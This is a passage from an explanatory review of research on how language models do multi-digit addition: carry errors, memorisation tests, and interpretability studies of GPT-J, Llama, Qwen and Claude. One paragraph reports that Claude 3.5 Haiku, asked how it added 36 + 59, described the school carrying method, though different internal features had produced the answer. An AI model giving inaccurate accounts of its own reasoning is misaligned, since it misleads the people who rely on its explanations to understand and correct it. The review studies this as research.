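Qwen3-4B, which writes one digit per token, showed this pattern on the 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The researchers stopped each answer at its first wrong digit, so earlier mistakes couldn't have caused the errors they studied. Off-by-one errors were most common near carry quantities of 1 and 2 and rarest halfway between whole numbers. The best-fitting curve had $\sigma = 0.05$ and accounted for 80% of the variation in the error rate ($R^2 = 0.80$). For a hundreds digit, noise of 0.05 would mean that the model's estimate of the last two columns' total is typically off by about 5.

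Two other models, Qwen3-8B on twelve-digit numbers ($\sigma \approx 0.05$) and Gemma 3 4B on ten-digit numbers ($\sigma \approx 0.07$), gave similar curves, with $R^2$ values of about 0.7. The noise grew from 0.05 with three addends to 0.12 with four and 0.25 with five.

The formula fails near zero. At $v_i = 0$ the first term is 50%, so the formula predicts that the model will lose a carry half the time, even though there is no carry. In 300 + 200, for example, it gives a 50% chance of a wrong hundreds digit. It also gives 50% for every units digit, because there are no digits to the right of the units. The formula has a similar problem at the top of the range. In 199 + 199 the carry quantity is 1.98, and the formula predicts a carry of 2 about a third of the time, although adding two numbers can never produce a carry of 2.

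The obvious fix is to drop the first term when the true carry is 0, and the second when the carry is already at its maximum. Wen and colleagues don't do this, though they note that the columns at the two ends of the number behave differently from the rest, and they omit ranges with few cases from their chart. The flaw hardly affects their fit, because when three random numbers are added, a carry quantity below 0.1 requires all three digits in the next column to be 0, which happens once in 1,000 times.

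A more serious problem is that the formula predicts too few mistakes. With $\sigma = 0.05$, it predicts an error in about 4% of digits, averaged over random sums, which would leave about two thirds of the answers entirely right. On a test set of 1,000 such sums, Qwen3-4B got 28.1% entirely right. Other kinds of mistake can't easily explain the difference, since 93% of the wrong digits that the researchers classified at one position were off by 1. The noise may be much larger in some columns than in others, or the fitted value of $\sigma$ may be too low.

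### Steering and correcting the carry

To test whether the estimate affects the output, Wen and colleagues changed activations in the last layer. They took columns whose raw sum ends in 3, where a carry of 1 gives the digit 4 and a carry of 2 gives 5. They found the direction from the average activation for a correct 4 to the average for a correct 5, then shifted individual activations along it until the model's answer changed.

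| Model's digit | Carry quantity | Push needed to change it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (correct) | 2.36 | -0.5 |
| 5 (should be 4) | 1.96 | -0.1 |
| 4 (should be 5) | 2.00 | +0.3 |
| 4 (correct) | 1.62 | +0.5 |

The wrong digits, whose carry quantities are close to 2, were easier to change than the correct ones, as the account predicts. But the last layer comes immediately before the output, so a direction that leads from 4 to 5 there may only raise the probability of writing 5. Any method of adding that gave two digits similar probabilities would produce the same result. The table also shows only four examples. An intervention in the middle layers, before the model has computed the digit, would be more convincing.

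The researchers also tried to correct the model's mistakes. They used one probe to read the last digit of the raw column sum and another to estimate the carry quantity. They replaced the model's digit if it didn't fit the raw column sum with any carry within 0.1 of the estimate. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.26% to 89.56%. It fixed 30% of the wrong digits and made about 2% of the right ones wrong.

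This shows that the activations often contain enough information to correct a wrong digit. It is weaker evidence that they encode this information as a carry quantity, because a single probe trained to predict the correct digit directly, with no reference to carries, reached 89.13%. On Qwen3-8B, the simpler probe did better, with 95.5% against 94.6%.

The carry seems to be the main source of error in these sums. With both probes and no tolerance around the estimate, accuracy was 86.7%. Using the true carry instead of the estimated one raised it to 96.0%, while using the true raw column sum raised it only to 90.5%. Part of this difference could arise because the carry is harder for a probe to read.

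### Three sums that separate the accounts

The two accounts disagree about which sums are hard. For the hundreds digit of the following sums, they predict these error rates:

| Sum | Tens digits add up to | Carry quantity | One-column lookahead | Noisy rounding ($\sigma = 0.05$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 345 + 255 = 600 | 9 | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 352 + 251 = 603 | 10 | 1.03 | 0% | 27% |
| 342 + 251 = 593 | 9 | 0.93 | 50% | 8% |

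In the second sum, the tens carry by themselves, so the lookahead rule never fails. Noisy rounding could still produce an error, because 1.03 is only 0.6 standard deviations above 1. In the third sum, the tens add up to 9, so the lookahead rule gives only a guess. Noisy rounding would fail there only if the noise raised the estimate by at least 1.4 standard deviations.

The percentages for noisy rounding are illustrative, since the noise level comes from a different task with longer numbers. With $\sigma = 0.02$, they would be 50%, 7% and almost 0%. The first stays at 50% however small $\sigma$ is, because any negative noise loses the carry.

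Baeumel and colleagues also describe a simpler version of their account, in which the model assumes there is no carry whenever the next column adds up to 9. That version fails only on the first sum, and fails every time. All four models got most cascading carries right, which rules it out. If a model does miss the carry in 345 + 255, we should expect an answer like 590 rather than 500, because it tends to write 391 for 401.

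Nobody seems to have published error rates for matched sums like these, but the five types of sum that Baeumel and colleagues tested are similar. If we assume random digits within each type, noisy rounding with $\sigma = 0.05$ predicts that, when the tens add up to 9, a model will get 68% of hundreds digits right if the units carry and 76% if they don't. Gemma 2 2B scored 68% and 75%. With $\sigma = 0.02$ the predictions are 81% and 90%, and Gemma 7B scored 81% and 86%. The lookahead rule predicts 50% in every case.

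Gemma 2 9B fits the formula less well. It did better with the carry (94%) than without it (80%), and the formula always predicts the reverse. A small bias towards carrying, added to the noise, could explain this.

The same data also count against the formula. When the units add up to 10, as in 236 + 124, the carry quantity for the tens is exactly 1, so the formula gives a 50% chance of a wrong tens digit at any noise level. About a fifth of the 100 sums with a carry from the units only should be of this kind, so the formula predicts about 10 wrong answers. Mistral got all 100 right, and Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 9B each got 99.

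A model could avoid such errors by rounding the carry quantity up to 1 once it reaches 0.95. With only one column to the right, the quantity moves in steps of 0.1, so no correct value lies between 0.9 and 1. The published formula instead puts the threshold at exactly 1 in every column.

The peaks in Qwen3-4B's errors at whole numbers don't by themselves distinguish noisy rounding from a one-column lookahead, because both produce them. With three addends, the lookahead rule gives only a guess at the carry when the next column adds up to 8, 9, 18 or 19, which happens only when the carry quantity is within 0.2 of 1 or 2. The two explanations predict peaks of different widths. At a distance of 0.05 from a whole number, the lookahead rule would be wrong about 44% of the time, and noisy rounding with the fitted value only 16%.

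The narrow fitted peaks favour noisy rounding. But 28% of the answers were entirely right, which is closer to the lookahead rule's prediction of about 40% than to the two thirds implied by the fitted noise. Overall, the evidence is against a strict one-column limit and favours some graded use of the columns beyond it, but it doesn't establish this particular formula.

A direct test would keep the carry quantity fixed and vary the next column. For example, 345 + 255 and 350 + 250 both have a carry quantity of 1.00, so noisy rounding would make them equally hard, while the lookahead rule leaves the carry undetermined only in the first. Longer numbers would make the test fairer, because models may have seen sums of round numbers more often. The test would be easy to run, since all the models in these experiments are openly available.

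### Computed or memorised

Under either account, whole-sum lookup is unlikely to explain the wrong answers. There are about $7 \times 10^{29}$ ways to choose three ten-digit numbers in order, so Qwen3-4B can't have stored their sums. A model could conceivably store the sums of two three-digit numbers, but it should then fail on sums that were rare in its training text, and there is no obvious reason why 246 + 155 should be rarer than 252 + 163. Mistral got every hundreds digit right on sums like 252 + 163 but got 23 out of 100 wrong on sums like 246 + 155.

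Errors that follow the carries show that the model sometimes adds using a procedure that carries, but not how often. The model could still recall some of its correct answers instead of computing them.

The procedure could itself rely on recall. Both accounts start from the raw column sum, which a model could look up in a table of single-digit sums. The one-column lookahead could even be done entirely with tables. A second table would give the carry for each pair of digits in the next column, with "unclear" for the ten pairs that add up to 9.

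Noisy rounding would require the model to treat part of each number as an approximate quantity, because it combines an exact digit from one column with an estimate of the value of everything to the right. In 352 + 251, the model could recall that 3 + 2 = 5 but would still have to estimate whether 52 + 51 reaches 100.

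## Testing whether sums were memorised

A model's errors alone can't show how many of its correct answers it recalled, so researchers also test for recall directly. They compare the model's answers to sums that were common in training with its answers to rare ones, or change a feature of the problem that should affect the answers only if the model is recalling them. They have also planted false sums in a model's training data. OpenAI searched GPT-3's training data for each test sum, but outsiders can rarely do this because most companies keep their training data private.

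### Common and rare numbers

A model that recalls sums should do best on those that appear most often in its training text. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi, Logan and colleagues tested this on GPT-J, a 2021 model whose training text is public. They counted how often each number occurs in that text, and how often two numbers occur within five words of each other.

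They then gave GPT-J 5,000 additions and 5,000 multiplications. The first number was below 100 and the second was between 1 and 50. They measured the effect of frequency by subtracting the accuracy on the least common tenth of the numbers (or pairs of numbers) from the accuracy on the most common tenth. The table shows the results with 16 solved examples in the prompt, and its last three columns give these gaps in percentage points.

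| Task | Accuracy | Ranked by first number | Ranked by both numbers | Ranked by first number and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 88.6% | 16.4 | 27.3 | 31.0 |
| Multiplication | 40.9% | 73.3 | 77.7 | 82.6 |

In multiplication, a gap of 82.6 points means GPT-J got at most 17.4% of the rarest problems right. The gap in addition was much smaller. If GPT-J did at least as well on the most common additions as it did on average, it got between 58% and 69% of the rarest ones right.

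Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to reason would do about equally well on common and rare numbers, so GPT-J's accuracy gaps between the two cast doubt on whether it had learned to reason. Recalling memorised sums would produce such gaps, and with only 5,000 different additions, GPT-J could conceivably have stored them all. But a model that computes its answers might also do better on common numbers, for at least three reasons.

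One reason is that the model may represent common numbers more accurately. To add 24 and 18, it has to work out the digits or value of 24 from its token, and it has more chances to learn this for a common number. It also gets more practice using common numbers in whatever procedure it has learned. Finally, common numbers may be easier to add. Small and round numbers are frequent in text, and adding a number to 20 never requires a carry from the units, while adding to 79 requires one for 90% of the second numbers in this test.

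Difficulty is a less convincing explanation for differences in accuracy when two numbers are almost the same size. For example, GPT-J's accuracy was more than 20 percentage points higher when multiplying by 24 than when multiplying by 23. The paper doesn't give a similar comparison for addition.

The gaps are larger for pairs of numbers than for single numbers, but this doesn't necessarily mean that models stored the sums. A pair is often common because both of its numbers are, so the larger gap could simply be the two numbers' separate effects added together. A more informative test would compare sums whose numbers are equally common, but which differ in how often the numbers appear together with their answer.

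Frequency also mattered when arithmetic wasn't the main difficulty. In another test, the researchers replaced "plus" with "#", so GPT-J had to infer from the examples that it should add. With 16 examples, its accuracy fell to 26.2%, and the gap for the first number and the answer rose to 49.9 points. GPT-J had answered most of the same sums correctly with ordinary wording, so it must often have failed to infer the operation. Common numbers may have helped it recognise that it should add, or suggested the right answer by association.

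### More sums than a model could store

Levy and Geva accept that frequency may be a more plausible explanation for older models, but argue that it can't explain Llama 3 8B's performance. This model gets about half of all sums of seven two-digit numbers right, and there are about $100^7 = 10^{14}$ such sums, far more than its training data could contain.

Llama 3 8B has about 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It would have to store more than 6,000 answers per parameter to memorise half of the sums. If the order of the numbers didn't matter, there would be about 24 billion different sums, but the model would still have to store about 12 billion answers, and its training data would have to include that many seven-number sums. Memorising whole sums therefore can't explain its success.

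This argument works without access to the training data or assumptions about how the model represents numbers, but it rules out recall only for the complete seven-number sum. A model could add the numbers one at a time and recall the result of each step. Before the last step the running total is at most 594, so a table of 59,500 two-number sums would cover every step of all $10^{14}$ problems. If each step were right 89% of the time, all six would be right about half the time.

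The table could be even smaller if the model adds the digits in each column separately. It could then start with a table of the 100 single-digit sums and some way of adding a digit to a larger running total. So Llama must combine information to solve these problems, but all the pieces it combines could come from memory.

The count doesn't rule out a value estimate either, since an estimate needs no stored sums. For an estimate to get half the answers exactly right, its noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.74, and more than 90% of the errors would then be off by 1. Llama's errors include multiples of ten, which is evidence against such an estimate.

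We also can't extend the argument to short sums. A model that computes the sum of seven numbers may still recall 25 + 25, which is surely common in its training text.

### Letters instead of digits

Another approach is to write the same problem in unfamiliar symbols. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* replaced the ten digits with letters. In one version, the letters u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c stand for 0 to 9, so 147 + 255 = 402 becomes dhy + avv = hua. A model can't have memorised many sums in this notation, but the method of adding is unchanged.

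The prompt for letters contained all 55 sums of two letters, a description of column addition and two worked examples. The prompt for ordinary digits included an instruction to think step by step. Both versions therefore let the models write out their working, unlike most of the experiments described so far. The numbers had up to 20 digits.

| Model | Correct with digits | Correct with letters |
|---|---|---|
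| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.1% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental version, with reasoning) | 99.2% | 56.0% |

The paper's abstract says that accuracy falls to 7.5% or less, but several models in its tables did better. The paper concludes that the models match patterns instead of applying the rules of addition.

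The drop is good evidence that these models don't have a method of adding that works equally well with any symbols, but much weaker evidence that they had memorised sums. Memorising whole sums can't explain the high scores with ordinary digits, because Qwen2.5-7B got 71% of sums of two 15-digit numbers right, and there are about $10^{30}$ such sums. A model that computes sums might also fail with letters if its procedure depends on what it has learned about digits. For example, if it represents a 7 as a point on a circle, it has to link the letter y to that point before it can use the same procedure.

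Tokenisation may also make the task harder, because a tokeniser that splits digits regularly may split a string of letters irregularly. The model then can't easily match the letters in each column. Putting spaces between the letters would test this. The model also has to look up every pair of letters in a long prompt, and one mistake is enough to make the answer wrong.

Slips of this kind could account for much of the collapse. Suppose a model adds letters column by column and gets each column right 75% of the time, independently. It will then correctly answer $0.75^d$ of the sums with $d$ columns. Below, I compare this with one set of results for Qwen2.5-7B, weighting each length within a range equally.

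| Digits in each number | Predicted with 75% per column | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 58% | 55.4% |
| 4–6 | 24% | 24.3% |
| 7–9 | 10% | 9.4% |
| 10–12 | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| 13–16 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 18–20 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The fit is close for a formula with a single adjustable number, which suggests that the model was following the column method in the prompt, but unreliably. However, in another breakdown in the same paper, Qwen2.5-7B scores only 29% for one to three digits and 0.07% for four to six, a much steeper fall than a constant slip rate can produce. The two sets of results can't both come from the same test conditions, so the fit is only suggestive.

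The researchers also gave familiar digits new meanings, for instance by swapping 0 and 1. Qwen2.5-7B then got only 1.3% of the shortest sums right and none of the longer ones. If the model only lacked stored sums, swapped digits should be no harder than letters, since both notations are new. The digits' usual meanings seem to interfere. We could check this by counting how many wrong answers are the ordinary sum of the digits as written, but we still couldn't tell whether the model had recalled that sum whole or worked it out from a table of single-digit sums.

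### Other number bases

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 on two-digit sums in base 10 and in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, which change the rule for carrying but keep most of the digits. In base 9, a column carries when it reaches nine, so 47 + 25 is 73 instead of 72. The units add up to twelve, which is one nine with three left over.

To check whether a model was ignoring the instruction about the base, the researchers also asked it which number comes after a given one. In base 9, for example, 20 comes after 18. The researchers chose bases 8 and 16 because these are relatively common, and 9 and 11 because these are rare.

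GPT-4 did consistently and substantially worse on the unfamiliar versions of the tasks, even when it could write out its reasoning. Whole-sum lookup is a serious possibility here, because two-digit sums in base 10 are few enough for a model to have stored them all. But a model with a single-digit table and a rule for carrying at ten would have the same trouble, since both would answer 72 to 47 + 25.

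Scores in other bases also need to be compared with the score of a model that ignores the base and adds in base 10. When neither column carries in base 9, the answer is the same as in base 10, so such a model would still get about 24% of random two-digit sums in base 9 right. A score at that level would be no evidence that a model can add in base 9.

Across all 11 of their tasks, Wu and colleagues found some ability that carried over to the new conditions, but also a reliance on narrow procedures that didn't. A model that adds correctly only in base 10 may therefore be using a procedure specific to that base rather than recalling memorised sums.

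### Reversing the numbers

A model that has memorised 147 + 255 = 402 may still get 255 + 147 wrong. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* tested models on 50,000 sums in both orders and counted how often a model got one order right and the other wrong. This happened thousands of times, even with the randomness in the models' output turned off. The paper treats this as evidence that the models don't grasp the rules of addition.

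But any model that makes mistakes will sometimes get a sum right in one order and wrong in the other. If it gets a share $p$ of sums right and its success in one order is independent of its success in the other, it will get the first order right and the second wrong in a share $p(1-p)$ of cases.

| Model | Accuracy | Expected from independent mistakes | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | about 11,000 | 11,918 |
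| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3% | about 12,300 | 13,324 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0% | about 7,100 | 7,442 |

The comparison is rough, because the accuracies come from tests with some randomness in the models' output. Still, the reported counts are close to what independent mistakes would produce. The paper is unclear about whether it also counted cases where only the second order is right. If it did, the expected counts double, and the models were more consistent than they would be if their mistakes were independent.

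If a model has stored sums, it should reliably get a sum right with the numbers in one order and wrong in the other. When the researchers turned the randomness on and required the same result in all ten attempts, the number of such cases fell to 1 for Llama 3 8B, 6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 151 for Qwen2.5-7B. The larger Llama 3.3 70B had 1,771, or 3.5%.

Even those cases are unlikely to come from memorised sums, since most of the numbers were too long for the model to have seen the sum in either order. A procedure that treats the two numbers differently is a better explanation. For example, Bie and colleagues found that most models, when they misaligned the numbers, nearly always moved the second one.

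### Sums inside word problems

Once a model has extracted the numbers and the operation from a question, the wording should matter little. In *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025) tested nine models on school word problems with the numbers changed. They collected the calculations that each model got wrong in its written solutions, then asked it to do the same calculations without the word problem.

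The models did much better on the bare calculations. The table of results doesn't label its counts, but judging from the text, they are probably the calculations the models still got wrong. If so, for problems with numbers from 100 to 1,000, Llama 3.2 3B corrected 1,353 of its 1,480 mistakes and GPT-4o corrected 20 of its 40.

Shrestha and colleagues hypothesise that models rely mostly on arithmetic memorised from bare calculations, which they can't use as well in word problems. But retesting only the calculations that a model got wrong would produce an improvement by itself. If a model had a 10% chance of getting any calculation wrong, whatever the wording, it would get about 90% of its mistakes right on a retest. To measure the effect of wording, we would also need to retest the calculations that the model originally got right, or put the failed ones into new word problems.

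If a real difference remained, memorisation would be only one possible explanation. A model can also use the wrong numbers from a word problem, because the text is longer and contains other numbers. A procedure learned from bare calculations might work only in that format, as a stored answer might. The retest covered other operations as well as addition, so its results aren't specific to sums.

In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, however, Qwen2.5-7B did better when the researchers put the additions into everyday language. Its accuracy rose from 89.3% to 97.0% on six-digit numbers and from 83.7% to 95.1% on eight-digit numbers, and it didn't do worse at any length. These problems probably required less planning than the multi-step ones, but the results show that surrounding a sum with words doesn't always make it harder.

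### Scoring single tokens

When a model writes out its reasoning, it may recall one part and compute another. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore scored each token separately for memorisation in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*. They used OLMo 2, whose training corpus is searchable.

For each token, the first score compares the probabilities of the model's 20 most probable continuations with how often each one follows the preceding words in the training data. The score is the rank correlation between probability and frequency, so it is 1 if the two orders match exactly. Two further scores count how often each continuation occurs together with words from the question and words from earlier in the answer.

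In ordinary school word problems, the score for the preceding words was the highest of the three for 67% of the wrong tokens. This doesn't mean recall caused 67% of the errors, because one score has to be the highest even if all three are low. If the three scores were equally likely to be the highest, the figure would be about 33%.

The scores help somewhat in finding mistakes. Within a faulty step, the token with the highest score was wrong 31% of the time, compared with 14% for a token chosen at random. But the scores measure agreement with frequency, so they have the same weakness as the test on GPT-J. If a model has computed that the next digit is either 4 or 5, and chooses 5 because it more often follows the preceding words, the score may be high even though computation ruled out the other eight digits.

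### Planting false sums

In all these tests, researchers have to infer what a model memorised. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) instead made sure that some of a model's answers could only come from memory. They trained a small four-layer network on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, and gave 5% of the sums a false answer. For example, the training data gave 7143 as the answer to 3012 + 2473, instead of 5485. Every digit of a false answer differed from the matching digit of the correct answer, so the network couldn't get any part of the false answer by adding correctly.

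The network trained on each sum about 600 times. It first learned to add. After 4,000 training steps, it gave the correct answer to almost all the sums with false labels, although it had never been shown those answers. After about 5,000 steps, it began to give the false labels instead. By the end of training, it had memorised nearly all of them and still got nearly all new sums right.

To test whether the network still computed the correct answers, the researchers looked at what it would write if it stopped after each layer. They concentrated on the first digit. After the third layer, the network's top choice was the correct digit for about half of the falsely labelled sums and the false digit for about a tenth. Always guessing the most common first digit would be right only about 22% of the time. After the fourth layer, the top choice was the false digit for almost every sum.

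So the network often computed the correct digit and then overrode it with the memorised one. When the researchers supplied the correct first digit, it wrote the rest of the correct answer almost perfectly. In the example, if given the 5, it would write 485 to complete 5485, even though it had learned to answer 7143.

The researchers also traced some of the changes to individual neurons. One neuron was normally active when the answer lay between 7,000 and 9,000, among other ranges. The correct answer to 3536 + 4028 is 7564, but the network was trained to give 6108. For this sum, the neuron's activity fell from 2.07 before memorisation to 0.18 afterwards. Memorisation had created a small exception in a part of the network that was also used for adding. When the researchers restored the earlier activity throughout a higher layer, the network lost much of its ability to recall false answers but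 still solved new sums.

The false answers didn't seem to be stored in a simple table either. When the researchers disabled the components that pass on the first digits of the two numbers, addition got much worse, but recall declined less. Disabling the components that pass on the second digits harmed recall about as much, but only mildly affected computing the first digit of the answer. Recall apparently drew on several parts of the question at once.

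This experiment shows that a network can both recall and compute an answer to the same sum. We can tell the two apart here only because the answers differ. If a model has memorised a correct sum, recall and computation give the same result, so we can't tell from its output which one determined the answer. It may not be possible to attribute each correct answer to one or the other.

Planted errors also differ from those that larger models usually make. Every digit of a planted answer is wrong, so its signed error is never a multiple of ten, whereas most of Llama 3 8B's errors in long sums are multiples of ten. False sums in ordinary text may often have just one wrong digit, so this difference alone doesn't rule them out as a source of errors. But Llama's training data is very unlikely to have included a false answer to every seven-number sum that the model got wrong.

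Du and colleagues found a similar sequence of correct and false answers across the layers of a larger network with half a billion parameters, which they also trained from scratch. They don't claim that networks always learn to add before they memorise, and they cite cases where the order is reversed. Their networks could only learn the false answers by memorising them, because no rule could produce them. A model trained on ordinary text has less need to store a correct sum once it can compute it.

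## What the model's internals say about its errors

Researchers can also look inside a model to see how it adds numbers. Most of these studies examine sums that the model gets right, so researchers often have to infer what wrong answers its method would give. We can then check those inferences against the mistakes that models actually make.

### Two routes to 36 + 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024, completes "36+59=". They built a second network that imitates part of the model using 30 million "features", many of which respond to something recognisable. They then traced which features activated which others.

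Researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 by two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit, using a table of single-digit sums. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. The model combines "near 92" with "ends in 5" and writes 95.

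When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method, in which you add the ones to get 15, carry the 1 and add the tens, but the same features as before had produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add in a different way. Asking a model for its method is therefore a poor way to find the cause of an error.

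The two methods also produce different errors. Combining an exact last digit with a rough estimate of the sum gives errors that are multiples of ten, usually 10 too high or 10 too low. For 36 + 59, an estimate of 88 would give 85 and an estimate of 103 would give 105. A pupil who forgets to carry would also write 85, but not 105.

This prediction follows from the two-route account. The paper's interventions on addition act on the last-digit route. In one, the model had to complete a citation with the year of a journal's 36th volume, which meant adding 36 and 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998. This shows that the stored table affects the output, but not what happens when the size route fails. The researchers also say that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts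 they tried.

### Removing the size or the last digit

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reports a more direct test. In that study, removing slow waves caused errors such as 10, 50 and 100, while removing fast ones caused errors smaller than 6.

The researchers took GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, and trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260 until it got 99.7% of new sums right. They then removed waves from its attention layers, which move information between tokens, and from its feed-forward layers, which process the information at each token. "Fast" waves are those that repeat about every 10 numbers or more often. The table shows the model's accuracy after these removals.

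| Waves removed | Attention layers | Feed-forward layers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The feed-forward layers thus supply most of the information about size, and the attention layers much of the information about the last digit. Damaging either set of layers produces the corresponding kind of error that we derived for the two-route account. However, this is a different model from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the researchers trained it specifically to add.

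When trained from scratch on the same sums, without first training on ordinary text, the same network got 94.4% right, showed no sign of the fast waves, and was often off by 1. It seems to have been estimating the answer's value. The comparison supports treating errors as evidence of method, because two networks with the same design made different errors when only one had a separate way to find the last digit.

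The study then looked at the natural errors of other models on similar sums. The wrong answer was off by a multiple of ten in 93% of errors for GPT-J, 73% for Microsoft's small Phi-2, 87% for Google's PaLM 2, and 100% for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Random wrong answers would give about 10%. Phi-2's figure is close to the 67% we'd expect from replacing one digit of a three-digit answer at random, but the others are higher, which fits better with the models getting the last digit exactly right. The main text doesn't give the number of errors behind each percentage, and GPT-4 probably made few on such short sums.

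### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number as a position on a line together with positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They call this shape a helix.

The models could add numbers by adding their angles on these circles. On the circle that repeats every 10, each step of 1 is 36 degrees, so 36 sits at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. The angles add up to 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which is the position of numbers ending in 5. The other circles work the same way, and the line helps with the overall size of the answer.

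To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with one number changed and then inserted activations for the original number. The real activations raised the score of the original answer by 8.34. Activations reconstructed from the helix alone raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much, while those reconstructed from a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. Removing the helix hurt the model's performance about as much as removing all the activations for that number.

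This is good evidence that GPT-J uses the helix, but weaker evidence that it adds by rotating the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that a helix for the answer appears in later layers, but they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers. The helix for the answer explained less of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour, so that model may use additional methods.

GPT-J's natural error rate on the sums was 19.5%, and more than half of its wrong answers were numbers. Of these numerical errors, 45.7% were too low by exactly 10 and 27.9% were too high by exactly 10. Replacing a digit at random would make the answer off by exactly 10 no more than about 10% of the time.

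Missed carries could explain the answers that were 10 too low only if the units digits in those sums added up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that such sums were not significantly more common when the error was -10 than otherwise, and they say this falsifies the explanation. A non-significant result can't rule out every missed carry, but GPT-J made at least 445 errors of -10, so the test should have had a good chance of detecting a difference even if missed carries caused only a fifth of them. Missed carries can't explain any of the +10 errors.

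The researchers instead blame the last stage, in which the model turns the helix into an answer. We can see why this stage would favour errors of 10 by adding up the support that the four circles give to an answer with signed error $e$. If all four count equally, the total is

$$S(e) = \cos\frac{2\pi e}{2} + \cos\frac{2\pi e}{5} + \cos\frac{2\pi e}{10} + \cos\frac{2\pi e}{100}$$

| Signed error | Support |
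|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 |
| ±1 | 1.12 |
| ±2 | 1.49 |
| ±5 | -0.05 |
| ±10 | 3.81 |
| ±20 | 3.31 |
| ±50 | 2.00 |

An answer that is off by 10 gets 95% as much support as the correct answer, while one that is off by 1 gets less than half as much. A little noise could therefore turn 95 into 85 or 105, but hardly ever into 94. The circles alone would also allow errors of 90 and 100, so the model needs the line to rule those out. Weighting the circles equally is a simplification, but the scores that GPT-J gives to possible answers do rise and fall mainly with a period of 10.

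GPT-J also tends to give smaller numbers higher scores, which Kantamneni and Tegmark use to explain why its answers are more often 10 too low than 10 too high. If these errors come from a size estimate with normally distributed noise, a downward bias of less than half a unit would be enough to produce this difference.

A straight line fits GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99 almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.997$). But a pure value estimate, made by adding positions along this line, gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, while GPT-J got more than 80% of them right.

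### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied some of the same models and reached a different conclusion. They examined Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on all four arithmetic operations. In Llama 3 8B, they found that about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic.

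Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern, such as an even first number, a result between 150 and 180, or a result with a particular remainder when divided by 5. Each one slightly raises the scores of answers that fit its pattern. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and argue that the models use neither a proper algorithm nor memorised answers.

To test this, they switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems that fit the pattern, and by less on problems that didn't. When they instead switched off 25 neurons per layer, chosen because their patterns matched a particular problem, Pythia-6.9B's accuracy fell to nearly zero.

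We can also derive some likely errors from this account. In the paper's running example, 226 - 68 = 158, one neuron supports answers from 150 to 180. Suppose others support answers that end in 8. Both kinds would support 168 and 178 as strongly as 158, so the model needs further neurons to choose between the three. If those further neurons support 158 too weakly, the signed error will be +10 or +20.

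Nikankin and colleagues looked for the cause of wrong answers using 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right and 50 that it got wrong. On average, the failed problems matched more heuristic neurons than the solved ones, but those neurons gave less total support to the correct answer. The difference was small, and so was the sample, but it suggests that the model had relevant heuristics for the failed problems and that they didn't support the right answer strongly enough.

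Nikankin and colleagues disagree with Kantamneni and Tegmark partly over terminology. If a neuron responds to every sum that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, Nikankin and colleagues call it a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe it as reading a circle that repeats every 5 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the most important neurons in GPT-J as combinations of waves, and these approximations achieved about 75% of the real neurons' performance. Nikankin and colleagues accept that the waves matter, but consider them only part of a more complex mechanism.

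It is still unclear whether the neurons carry out one organised procedure or many loosely related ones. This is hard to tell from wrong sums, because either could produce an answer that has the right last digit but is off by 10.

### A circuit for each digit

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) propose that a model uses separate groups of neurons to compute the units, tens and hundreds. They used sums without carries to look for neurons whose activity depends on the digits in one column. They then replaced one group's activity with its activity from another sum.

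For instance, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. If the units neurons control only the units digit, moving their activity from the second sum to the first should change the first answer to 573. The next table shows how often such swaps produced exactly the intended answer over 200 pairs of sums.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
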